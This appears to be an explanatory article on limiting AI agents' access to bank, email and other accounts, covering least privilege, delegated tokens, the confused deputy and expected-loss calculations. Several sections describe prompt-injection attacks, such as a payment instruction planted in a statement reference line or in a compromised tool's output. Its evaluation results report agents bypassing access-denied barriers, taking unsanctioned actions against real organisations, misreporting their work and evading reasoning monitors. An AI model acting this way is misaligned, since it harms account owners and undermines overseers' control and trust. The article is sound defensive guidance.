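# Which accounts to withhold from autonomous AI agents, and why

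## Accounts, credentials and least privilege

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, such as logging in, sending a message or making a payment, with little or no human input at each step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a person states a task in ordinary language and an AI model works through it by calling tools in a loop. A tool may be a web browser, an email search or a program that writes files. Many useful tools require a login, so anyone who uses an agent has to decide which accounts it can access and how much it can do in each. Mistakes are harder to undo in some accounts than in others. An owner can restore a deleted calendar entry in a minute, but a cryptocurrency payment may be impossible to reverse.

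A woman might ask an agent to go through her bank statement and find the subscriptions she pays for but no longer uses. The agent only has to read the statement and report what it finds. But her account also lets her pay strangers and change her contact details, and whether the agent can do those things too depends on how she gives it access.

### What an account is to a computer

To a computer, an account is a set of actions permitted to anyone who presents the right credential. A credential is whatever proves to a service that it should allow a request, such as a password, key, code or token. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a model that still holds, in which a wall with a door surrounds each thing worth protecting, and a guard at the door demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor has. The guard does not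 check what the visitor intends to do, so a correct password opens the account to its owner, a thief or an agent alike.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that requester may take a particular action. People often confuse the two. A bank can authenticate a customer correctly and still make a payment the customer never wanted, because a valid login doesn't show that the customer wanted that payment.

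Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of permissions a principal and treat it as the unit of accountability. In practice, the principal is the name in the log when something goes wrong. An agent can access a service under its owner's name, with a token the service issues to it, or under its own name.

### Three ways in

The quickest way to give an agent access to an account is to hand over the owner's credential. She types her bank password into the agent's settings, or lets the agent use a browser in which she is already signed in. A signed-in browser holds a session, which the bank's site accepts in place of the password until it expires. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes login standards, calls this impersonation. The agent appears to the bank as its customer, and the bank can hardly distinguish the agent's clicks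 from hers in its log. An agent that works through the screen also bypasses the controls that services build for programs, because those controls are on the programming interface, not the web page.

The bank also cannot set a limit that applies only to the agent. If the owner can add a payee, so can the agent. To shut it out, she has to change the password or end the session, which may also sign out her own devices. Web Bot Auth, a proposal before the Internet Engineering Task Force, would have agent platforms sign their web requests cryptographically so that a site could recognise them. That would help with the log, but as South describes it, the scheme establishes a baseline of trust on the open web and leaves fine-grained permissions to other mechanisms.

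A delegated token is a credential that a service issues to an agent or app in the agent's or app's own name. The account owner can limit what the token covers and how long it lasts, and can revoke it without changing her password. The usual standard is OAuth. The agent's software sends the owner to the bank's own sign-in page, where she logs in, reviews the access the agent is requesting and approves it. The bank then issues a token, which the agent attaches to each request. The agent never learns her password. For the subscriptions job, the token might cover only the list of transactions and expire within an hour. This is read-only access, which means the agent can see the account's data but can't change it or move money.

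How much the bank can see depends on the kind of token. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an "on-behalf-of" exchange, in which the agent presents its own credential and the user's token, and receives a new token that carries the two identities in separate fields. The log can then show which agent acted and for which customer. *AI Identity* warns that without such changes, agents using OAuth tend to fall back on replaying the user's token or holding a fixed key with broad access. South noted in October 2025 that typical agent set-ups did not yet aim for tokens that carry both identities.

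Tokens do limit what an agent can do, but only coarsely. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "send email" doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task. Likewise, a scope for reading transactions would cover her medical bills as well as her streaming services. A newer extension to OAuth lets a token carry the details of a single transaction, which helps with payments but doesn't tie the token to a task that someone described in a sentence.

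Cancelling a token is easier than changing a password, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), revocation blocks future reads, but a request the agent has already submitted may still go through unless the service stops it, and recipients keep any information they have received. Revocation is harder when an agent has delegated part of its authority to other agents, a problem South considers largely unsolved. He suggests credentials that work only a fixed number of times, which puts a known limit on how often they can be misused if cancellation comes late.

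The remaining option is to give the agent its own account. Companies have long given programs their own logins, called service accounts. Suppose the bank lets a customer add a second user with view-only access, as she might for a bookkeeper, and she gives that login to the agent. The bank can then log the agent's actions under a separate name and enforce separate permissions, and she can delete the agent's user without affecting her own.

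This arrangement has weaknesses too. The log shows the agent but not necessarily the person behind the request, which matters much more when forty employees share an agent than when one customer uses it. The credential is also often a static key, a long fixed string that works for whoever holds it. Surapani and colleagues describe its revocation as manual and irregular. South adds that cancelling an agent's credentials may leave its registration and trust relationships in place, so the owner should remove the identity as well.

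*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between identities for a user, an agent and a single task. A task identity expires soon after the work is done. But if a service offers neither tokens nor a way to add a second user, the owner's only options are to share her password or keep the agent out.

### Least privilege and separation of privilege

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protecting information matter most here. One is least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of suspects when somebody misuses a privilege. An agent with read-only access to transactions can misreport the subscriptions, but it cannot pay the wrong company, and it can be ruled out as a suspect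 if money goes missing.

Least privilege applies to agents at several levels. Surapani and colleagues ask which tools the agent can call at all, whether the current step needs the tool, which recipient or amount the call specifies, how much data comes back, and what the agent may pass on to a helper. The subscriptions job needs payees, dates and amounts but not the full account number, so a careful design would leave that number out of the data returned.

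Separation of privilege means that an action requires two keys, held by different people or programs. Saltzer and Schroeder give the examples of a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command. They argue that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can then defeat the protection. For an agent, one key might be its token and the other a confirmation that the owner gives on her phone. OpenID standards already cover this. The agent asks for approval through a back channel, and the login provider sends a prompt to a device that the user registered earlier. The agent must not be able to get the second key itself, as it could if the key were a code sent to an email account it can read.

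A third principle of theirs, fail-safe defaults, says that access should be denied unless it is explicitly permitted. People notice when somebody forgets to grant a right, because the work stops, but a forgotten prohibition is easy to miss because everything appears to run normally. The authors thought the eight principles served best as warnings, not as absolute rules.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority a program has. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy showed that it also matters on whose behalf the program uses that authority. His story, which he calls nearly true, comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that turns a programmer's text into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging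 output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

The user did not need to break into anything. The compiler was a "confused deputy", a program with authority that does damage for someone who lacks it. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" because it drew authority from the user for one job and from the system for another, and had no way to keep the two apart. He found the obvious fixes inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files, and a command for switching between the two authorities worked only until some programs needed more than two. He favoured capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as unforgeable tickets that prove the bearer's right to a particular object. With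 capabilities, the user must give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and he cannot give it one for the billing file because he never had one.

An agent is in the compiler's position, but the problem is worse because the request can arrive inside the material the agent reads. Prompt injection is text planted in that material that the agent takes as an instruction. Suppose a stranger sends the woman a penny and writes an instruction to transfer money in the reference line, which her bank prints on her statement. If the agent has read-only access, it may be fooled but will be unable to pay. If it has her password, the transfer may go through, and the bank will log it as a payment by its customer.

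*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a compromised flight-search tool returns a note telling a travel agent program to authorise a $500 payment. Surapani and colleagues describe a longer attack. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, and the read-only restriction is lost in the handover. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

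Christodorescu and colleagues explain why an agent cannot ignore every instruction it comes across while working. An agent that summarises one bug report may find that the bug depends on another and sensibly decide to read that report too. This differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it stretches the task. Zhou and Zhang base the distinction on authority. If the user has already agreed to send Alice a report, the agent may get her address from a trusted directory. An instruction in a document to send a copy to Bob goes beyond what the user agreed to, however relevant it looks.

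Read-only access is not enough to make an account safe either. An agent that can read bank statements and send email can be induced to email a statement to a stranger, even though each permission is fairly harmless on its own.

### Why an agent strains least privilege

Least privilege assumes that somebody can list what a job needs, which is possible for a phone app. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of Android, where a developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks, picks its permissions from a menu and shows them to the user. An analyst can later read the code to check whether the app needs those permissions. An agent has no equivalent app or developer. It works from a request in ordinary language, which may change a minute later.

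In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers keep code and discuss faults, to say that the work is done. The agent should be allowed to open that page and write in its comment box, but not to touch anything else in GitLab or the browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, those permissions are wrong for the new task. Clearing the agent's working memory and starting again would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Otherwise the system has to draw up new permissions while that memory contains text from strangers.

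The subscriptions job has the same problem. A bank statement shows what the woman pays for but not what she uses. To find out, the agent might need her viewing history from a streaming service, or her email, or it might just ask her. Nobody knows which until the agent has read the statement.

For Zhou and Zhang, least privilege therefore begins with the choice of plan. Write *g* for the goal, Π<sub>q</sub>(*g*) for the plans that reach it with at least quality *q*, *A*(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires, and *G* for the permissions the agent already has. The agent should look for

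π ∈ Π<sub>q</sub>(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*,

that is, a good enough plan that needs nothing new. Only if it finds none should it ask for more, settle for a lesser result or ask what the user meant. In one plan for the subscriptions job, the agent logs in to the bank and the mailbox and compares them. Every permission in that plan may be indispensable to it, so trimming the plan's permissions gains nothing. In another, the owner downloads the statement, gives the agent the file and answers a few questions about the charges it picks out. That plan needs no credential at all. It costs her ten minutes, perhaps, and whether those minutes are worth saving is a fair question, but a list of permissions drawn up for the first plan would never have raised it.

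South observes that approving a flexible agent's access in advance conflicts with least privilege, while asking the user about every action produces consent fatigue, in which people approve by reflex. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages, with a small initial grant that lets the agent look around and a separate request for whatever its chosen plan still lacks. This seems the most sensible option, though it relies on people reading the second request.

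### Withholding an account and limiting it

Withholding an account means giving the agent no credential, logged-in session or token that lets it act in the account. Limiting an account means letting the agent in with fewer powers than the owner has, for example through read-only access, a token that expires tonight, or a requirement that the owner confirm payments. The agent can sometimes still do the task when an account is withheld, for example by working from a downloaded statement.

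If the woman tells the agent never to move money, it will probably comply, but it will still have permission to move money. Surapani and colleagues insist that something outside the model has to be able to refuse the actions it proposes, though they grant that training usefully reduces how many unauthorised actions agents propose. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a guard that correctly refuses 99 per cent of the time. An attacker can keep trying to find the one per cent where it fails.

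People can also give an agent access to an account by accident. If someone lets an agent use her everyday browser while she is signed in to her bank, the agent can get into the account even though she never told it her password.

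## How an AI agent comes to misuse an account

An agent with access to an account can misuse it in three ways. It may follow an instruction that someone planted in material it reads. It may make a mistake, such as misreading a request, paying the wrong person or working in the wrong system. Or it may take a step nobody asked for because that step helps it finish the task. Stolen passwords and keys are a separate danger, since a thief who has them can use the account without the agent.

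The difference between an attack and a mistake matters when deciding which accounts to withhold. An attacker can reword a failed instruction and try again, but nobody is trying to cause a mistake. A filter for planted instructions will not catch a payment that went wrong because the owner's request was ambiguous.

### Planted instructions

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on agents. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, describes an imaginary company that makes ordinary decisions and uses a procurement agent to manage its purchase approvals and its messages to suppliers.

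To save its staff trouble, a company gives its procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, the company's other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and accept its actions without checking them.

The agent also uses a tool that everyone regards as low risk, such as one that looks up delivery dates. An attacker compromises this tool and inserts carefully worded requests to the agent into the text the tool returns. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, and no alert goes off because it has permission to do both. The audit log shows a trusted agent approving a payment, so the company takes longer to notice the misuse.

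The agencies call this a confused deputy, the same fault that Hardy found in his compiler. The delivery-date tool was dangerous because its output went to an agent that could make payments. The tool itself could not pay anyone, so a company that ranked its tools by what each can do directly would place it near the bottom.

Checking permissions again at each payment might have helped, as another of the agencies' scenarios suggests. There, a customer-support agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions made when it started up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component can therefore use account-management functions that should have required a new check, and from there reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies' general advice, which is stricter than either remedy, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give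 them broad access. That would rule out the procurement agent as described.

These scenarios are invented, but Christodorescu and colleagues collected eleven attacks on real products, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code, partly to show that attackers don't need sophisticated technical tools. The most common failure they recorded was insecure information flow, in which data comes from or goes to somewhere it shouldn't. In two cases a person was the weak link, so adding a human to the process does not always stop an attack.

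### How often planted instructions succeed

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to measure this. It tested agents in simulated applications, including a bank, where the data they read contained planted instructions. Developers now publish similar results in system cards, the documents that report a new model's safety tests. Several use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm, in which a successful attack might steal data, destroy data or make an unauthorised payment.

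The success rate of a single attack can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can try many times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for an earlier model from the developer Anthropic. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, but an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63 per cent of the time.

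Newer models do much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 and its rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for OpenAI's current flagship on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's collection. The table also includes a February 2026 test, reported by the technology news site VentureBeat, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface.

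| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's figures | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's figures | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
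| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, Anthropic's figures | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, OpenAI's figures | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, OpenAI's figures | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with different results for the same number of attempts, so the two developers must have used different attacks or settings. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Opus 5, at 2.0 per cent, is four times as robust as Astra, at 8.5 per cent. Comparisons within one developer's figures are safer. In OpenAI's figures, the rate fell by about two thirds from Sol to Astra.

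The effect of repetition can be estimated. If each attempt succeeded with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts a 38 per cent chance of success within ten attempts and 99 per cent within a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent, so repetition helped attackers a lot, but less than the formula predicts. This is probably because *p* is an average over different situations, including some where almost any attack succeeds and others where nearly all fail.

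The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any added safeguards. On the graphical interface, attackers succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. A good result in coding is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be safe when it uses a bank's website through the graphical interface.

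Browser agents have also quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test the card reports.

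Almost all of these figures come from the developers, even where an outside firm built the test. OpenAI also tests its models with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of the instructions planted in that test, up from 96.23 per cent. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the result mainly shows how well the model resists attacks like those it trained on. Gray Swan's attacks are probably a better guide to what a stranger might achieve.

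### Honest mistakes

Suppose the woman with the unused subscriptions now lets her agent make payments, and asks it to pay Sam for the boiler repair. Her payee list has two Sams. The agent picks the one she paid most recently, her nephew, and enters the amount from the repair invoice. The bank receives a valid credential, a real payee and a sum she can afford, so it makes the payment. The agent then tells her it has paid for the repair.

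An agent can also misuse an account by misreading a request. If a user asks it to "deal with" her unused subscriptions, she may want a list, but the agent may take the request as permission to cancel them. Confusing a test system with the live one is more of a problem for companies, which often keep a practice copy that looks just like the real system. An agent with credentials for both can send a real payment when it means to send a test one, or delete live records because it believes they are test data.

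The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call misread intent a common risk but give no rate for it. OpenAI measured a similar problem by testing models in realistic email, messaging, web, project-management and sales applications. Ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complicated permissions made mistakes easy, but every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised transaction in 38.0 per cent of the relevant cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 6.8 per cent.

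OpenAI then gave the models the written confirmation policy that its users get by default, which requires a model to stop and ask in certain cases, such as before buying something or sending certain messages. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell to 7.4 per cent and Astra's to 4.3 per cent. The policy lowered Sol's rate nearly as much as replacing Sol with Astra would have. But Astra still made some unauthorised transactions under the policy, and its rate of leaking data barely changed, from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent.

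These tasks were designed to cause errors, so the failure rate of one in 23 is not an estimate for everyday payments. The category includes both purchases made without approval and payments to the wrong person. The test shows that a capable model can make an unauthorised payment when no attacker is involved and a safe option is available.

An owner may not find out about a mistake from the agent either. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to elicit false reports, such as claims to have checked something the model hadn't, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave out of its final message that the search tool was unavailable. Astra is clearly better, but the woman should still check the payment in her bank's own record.

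### Actions nobody asked for

An agent sometimes goes beyond what its owner authorised even though it understands the request and nobody has deceived it. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company tells an agent to keep a system running as much as possible, and the agent turns off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, since the agent achieves the stated goal by making the system less safe.

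Blocked access can lead an agent to misuse an account. One of OpenAI's tests checked whether models working in a professional setting would respect a barrier such as an access-denied message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19 per cent. Most of the situations were low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outside controls that might have stopped the models. Even so, an owner shouldn't assume that an agent will give up after being denied access once, especially if it has a second login that would work.

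The most serious published count of unsanctioned actions by AI agents comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers a cyber security challenge that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 such actions, all taken on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

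Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but that rate can't be applied to products people can buy, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The 19 actions also weren't independent, since most came from one sustained effort by one agent. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

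In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope. This may have pushed the agent towards forbidden methods, and AISI thinks it did. However, agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not told them to avoid using the live internet to solve the challenge, because it hadn't thought this necessary.

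Anthropic found similar problems when it reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Like AISI's, these tests measured hacking ability, and hacking is very different from managing a household's bills.

In a test closer to ordinary use, OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave an automated process broader permissions than it needed. OpenAI describes the overall prevalence as very low, and Astra received about half as many of the more serious warnings as Sol. But an agent that grants excessive permissions can undo its owner's limits on access, and those permissions may outlast the task.

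### Whether better models will remove the problem

A reasonable objection to withholding accounts is that the models that fail in these ways will soon be obsolete. The measurements give this some support, since successful injections, unauthorised transactions and attempts to get round barriers all became less common from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also reports that the company's newest model is much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside its limits.

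The objection is most convincing for honest mistakes, where no one is studying the model's remaining errors to cause more of them. If a new model makes half as many wrong payments on the same tasks, its owner should lose about half as much money. She may then give it more tasks, though, and even a low error rate can add up over many payments.

Attackers can send one planted instruction to many agents at almost no cost. At Opus 5's attack success rate of 0.2 per cent per attempt, a message that reached 10,000 agents would succeed against about 20 of them. This estimate assumes that the message is as strong as the benchmark's attacks and that the agents resemble the one tested, and either assumption may be wrong. An attacker's messages might also succeed more often than attacks in the benchmark do, because he can write new ones while the benchmark uses known ones. Christodorescu and colleagues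 point out that attackers can search systematically for inputs that look harmless but still cause a violation. GPT-Red shows that a model can do much of this search.

An AI agent may still be vulnerable even if no attack succeeds in testing. Opus 5 withstood attack in all 129 browser scenarios tested. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent might meet, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3 per cent of situations, at the 95 per cent confidence level. But attackers don't pick situations at random. OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

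Part of the improvement comes from safeguards around the model, which account for the difference between 31.5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 in a browser. Another company's software may not provide the same protection, so a result in a system card does not automatically apply to every product built on that model.

A further problem with unrequested actions is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of this, and OpenAI lists it among the limits on its own results. OpenAI also found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, and on most measures Astra stays within limits better than Sol. But the findings still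 make it harder to confirm that an agent that behaved well in testing will also behave well in someone's account.

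## How to decide which accounts to withhold

Even the best safety results leave some chance that an agent will misuse an account. The owner can do little about that chance, but she can choose which accounts it applies to. Five questions about an account help her choose:

1. Can she undo a wrong act, and how long is the reversal window, the time during which she still can?
2. How long will it take her, or anyone else, to notice?
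3. How much can she lose at once?
4. Which other accounts does this one open?
5. Who bears the loss?

The account holder should answer these questions for everything the credential permits, whatever task she has in mind. If she gives an agent her bank password so that it can read a statement, the questions apply to transfers too.

### Undoing a wrong act

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests a default policy for each. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

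| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested default | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing changes | Act alone | Reading a list of transactions |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved version, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the owner | Editing a private note that has a backup |
| Compensable | A further step that reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Booking a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee |
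| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Changing who can log in |
| Irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act alone | Emailing a private document to a stranger |

The owner can restore things exactly only if she has a full record of how they were, she can put them back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A bank transfer to a stranger meets only the first condition. Her statement shows the old balance, but she can't take the money back herself, and the stranger already has it.

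An act may be irreversible even when the software has an undo command. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor didn't come back in any of them. They also restored saved copies of files that an agent had changed and someone else had later edited, which erased the later edits every time. Similarly, an owner who restores Sunday's backup of her contacts on Friday would lose any contacts she had added since.

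*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that designers describe an undo by the consequences it reverses rather than by the command. It also recommends requiring stronger evidence and more independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

### Noticing in time

In practice, an act is recoverable only if somebody notices it while it can still be reversed. Suppose a bank will reverse a wrong payment for ten days (an invented figure; real rules vary with the type of payment). If the woman with the subscriptions checks her statement every 30 days, and a mistake is equally likely on any day, she has a one in three chance of catching it in time. If she checks every week, she will have at least three days left to report it, provided she recognises the payment as wrong.

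A bank alert for every payment would cut the delay to minutes. Even when she can't reverse the payment, early notice lets her shut the agent out before it makes another.

### The sum exposed, the reach and who pays

The balance is a first estimate of how much the account's owner could lose. An overdraft or a linked savings account raises that estimate, and a spending limit lowers it. The possible loss also depends on how long it takes someone to notice. With a limit of $1,000 a day, an agent could spend $30,000 in a month when nobody checks the account. Some losses can't be estimated from a balance, such as when an agent sends the owner's medical letters to a stranger.

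An account's reach is the set of other accounts that someone who controls it can get into. Even if an email account holds no money, whoever controls it may be able to reset the password of an account that does. The email account's exposure therefore includes the exposure of the accounts within its reach.

An agent's mistake can harm people other than the person who granted it access. A bookkeeper who lets an agent into her clients' tax accounts saves her own time but puts their money at risk, so she may grant access too freely. *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls for a way for people who never delegated anything to an agent to contest its acts. A customer should be able to get a record corrected without access to an employee's agent software, and should have enough time to do it. If the people at risk have neither a way to correct the record nor enough time, that is a reason to withhold the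 account even when the bookkeeper could afford the loss.

### An illustrative calculation

The formula for repeated attacks also applies to ordinary tasks. If *p* is now the chance that an agent does something harmful in one task, the chance of at least one harmful act in *n* independent tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An agent that does 20 tasks a week does 1,040 in a year. If the chance of a harmful act on each task, *p*, is 0.001, the chance of at least one in the year is about 65 per cent.

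The expected loss is that chance multiplied by the sum exposed and by the share of it that the owner would not get back. The table shows this for three accounts, using invented inputs. The calculation counts at most one loss and assumes that a harmful act takes the whole sum.

| Account | Sum exposed | Share recovered | Lost for good after a harmful act | Expected unrecovered loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
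| Card capped at $500 | $500 | 80% | $100 | $65 |
| Savings | $40,000 | 10% | $36,000 | $23,300 |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | $5,000 | None | $5,000 | $3,200 |

The wallet is the only account from which she would recover nothing, but her expected loss from the savings account is about seven times as large. If she kept $100 in the wallet, her expected loss from it would be $65, the same as from the card. An unrecoverable loss matters in proportion to the amount at risk, so she can reasonably let an agent use a wallet that holds little money.

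Engineers who automate repairs to computer systems use similar reasoning. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) scores each proposed repair as

1 − (*B* / *B*<sub>max</sub>) × (1 − *r*),

where *B* is the blast radius, or how much of the system the repair could affect, *B*<sub>max</sub> is the largest blast radius among the repairs under consideration, and *r* runs from 0 to 1 according to how easily someone could reverse it. The software goes ahead alone if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. Restarting a service has an *r* of only 0.1, but the software may still do it alone if the restart affects no more than 44 per cent of what the most far-reaching repair would.

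That formula works less well for a household because it compares each option with the largest one. If the blast radius is measured in dollars, the $5,000 wallet would score 0.875 beside the $40,000 savings and pass easily, but it would score zero if it were her only account. She would be risking $5,000 in both cases, so she should use the dollar amount itself.

The results also depend heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured for an ordinary household's agent. If the agent were ten times as reliable, the expected loss from the savings would fall to about $3,600. It would fall to the card's $65 only if the agent did something harmful in about one task in 575,000.

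### Where the average misleads

If such a reliable agent existed, the expected loss would be $65 for each account, but the woman would have a 65 per cent chance of losing $100 from the card and about a one in 550 chance of losing $36,000 from her savings. A company with thousands of similar accounts might treat these risks as equivalent, because its losses each year would be close to the average. The woman can't spread the risk this way because she has only one savings account, which may hold the deposit for her house.

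The recovery rate is also an average. A rate of 10 per cent may mean that one victim in ten gets everything back and the other nine get nothing, so she should plan for losing all $40,000.

An account owner should first decide how much she could permanently lose without serious harm, and withhold any account whose worst-case loss would exceed that limit, however reliable the agent seems. For each remaining account, she can compare the expected loss with the value of the work the agent would do.

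The formula also assumes that harmful acts are independent, but an attacker who finds a message that fools an agent will send it again, and the agent will probably fall for it again. At one harmful act per thousand tasks, owners suffer an average of 1.04 a year whether or not the acts are independent. If they are independent, about two thirds of owners suffer at least one a year, and those owners suffer 1.6 on average. If attackers concentrate on one owner in ten, that owner suffers about ten a year and the other nine suffer none. In that case, the formula overstates an owner's chance of being a victim and understates how many harmful acts a victim suffers.

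If the first theft empties a savings account, further attacks add little to the loss, but thieves can steal from a card repeatedly. If the card's $500 limit resets every month, attackers could take $6,000 in a year. Even if she recovered 80 per cent, she would lose $1,200, twelve times the figure in the table.

Failures can also affect many owners at once. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) points out that many agents run on the same underlying model, so one faulty update could cause failures in all of them. For the same reason, having a second agent check the first protects an owner less than she might expect if both use the same model.

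### How often agents act irreversibly

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers using its models through its programming interface. About 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Even that small share can add up, because a task can take many calls. If each of the 1,040 tasks took 25 calls, the same rate would produce about 208 irreversible acts a year. The owner would want most of them, but in each one the agent could make a mistake she couldn't reverse.

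The rate for an agent that handles money is probably higher. Nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, and a long coding job with hundreds of file edits counts hundreds of times. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call separately, so it could miss a series of reversible steps that together did lasting damage. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions were real or part of a test.

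Waghmare and Sufi count the tools agents can use, and their figure is much higher. Their draft labels mark 115 of 536 tools, or 21 per cent, as irreversible. The two figures are compatible, since an agent may have a tool for deleting a database but rarely use it. But the labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe.

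Agents are also getting more tools that change things. Stein, who works at AISI and the University of Oxford, tracked public tools for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that act, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of usage, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated usage from downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran the tool. He also found rapid growth in tools for financial transactions.

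### What governments advise

The Five Eyes rule from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and rules out broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. A company that followed it would keep agents out of its payroll and main bank account but could let one book meeting rooms.

This advice is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. It doesn't set a sum of money above which a task stops being low-risk, but it recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. These criteria overlap with the five questions but leave out how soon anyone would notice.

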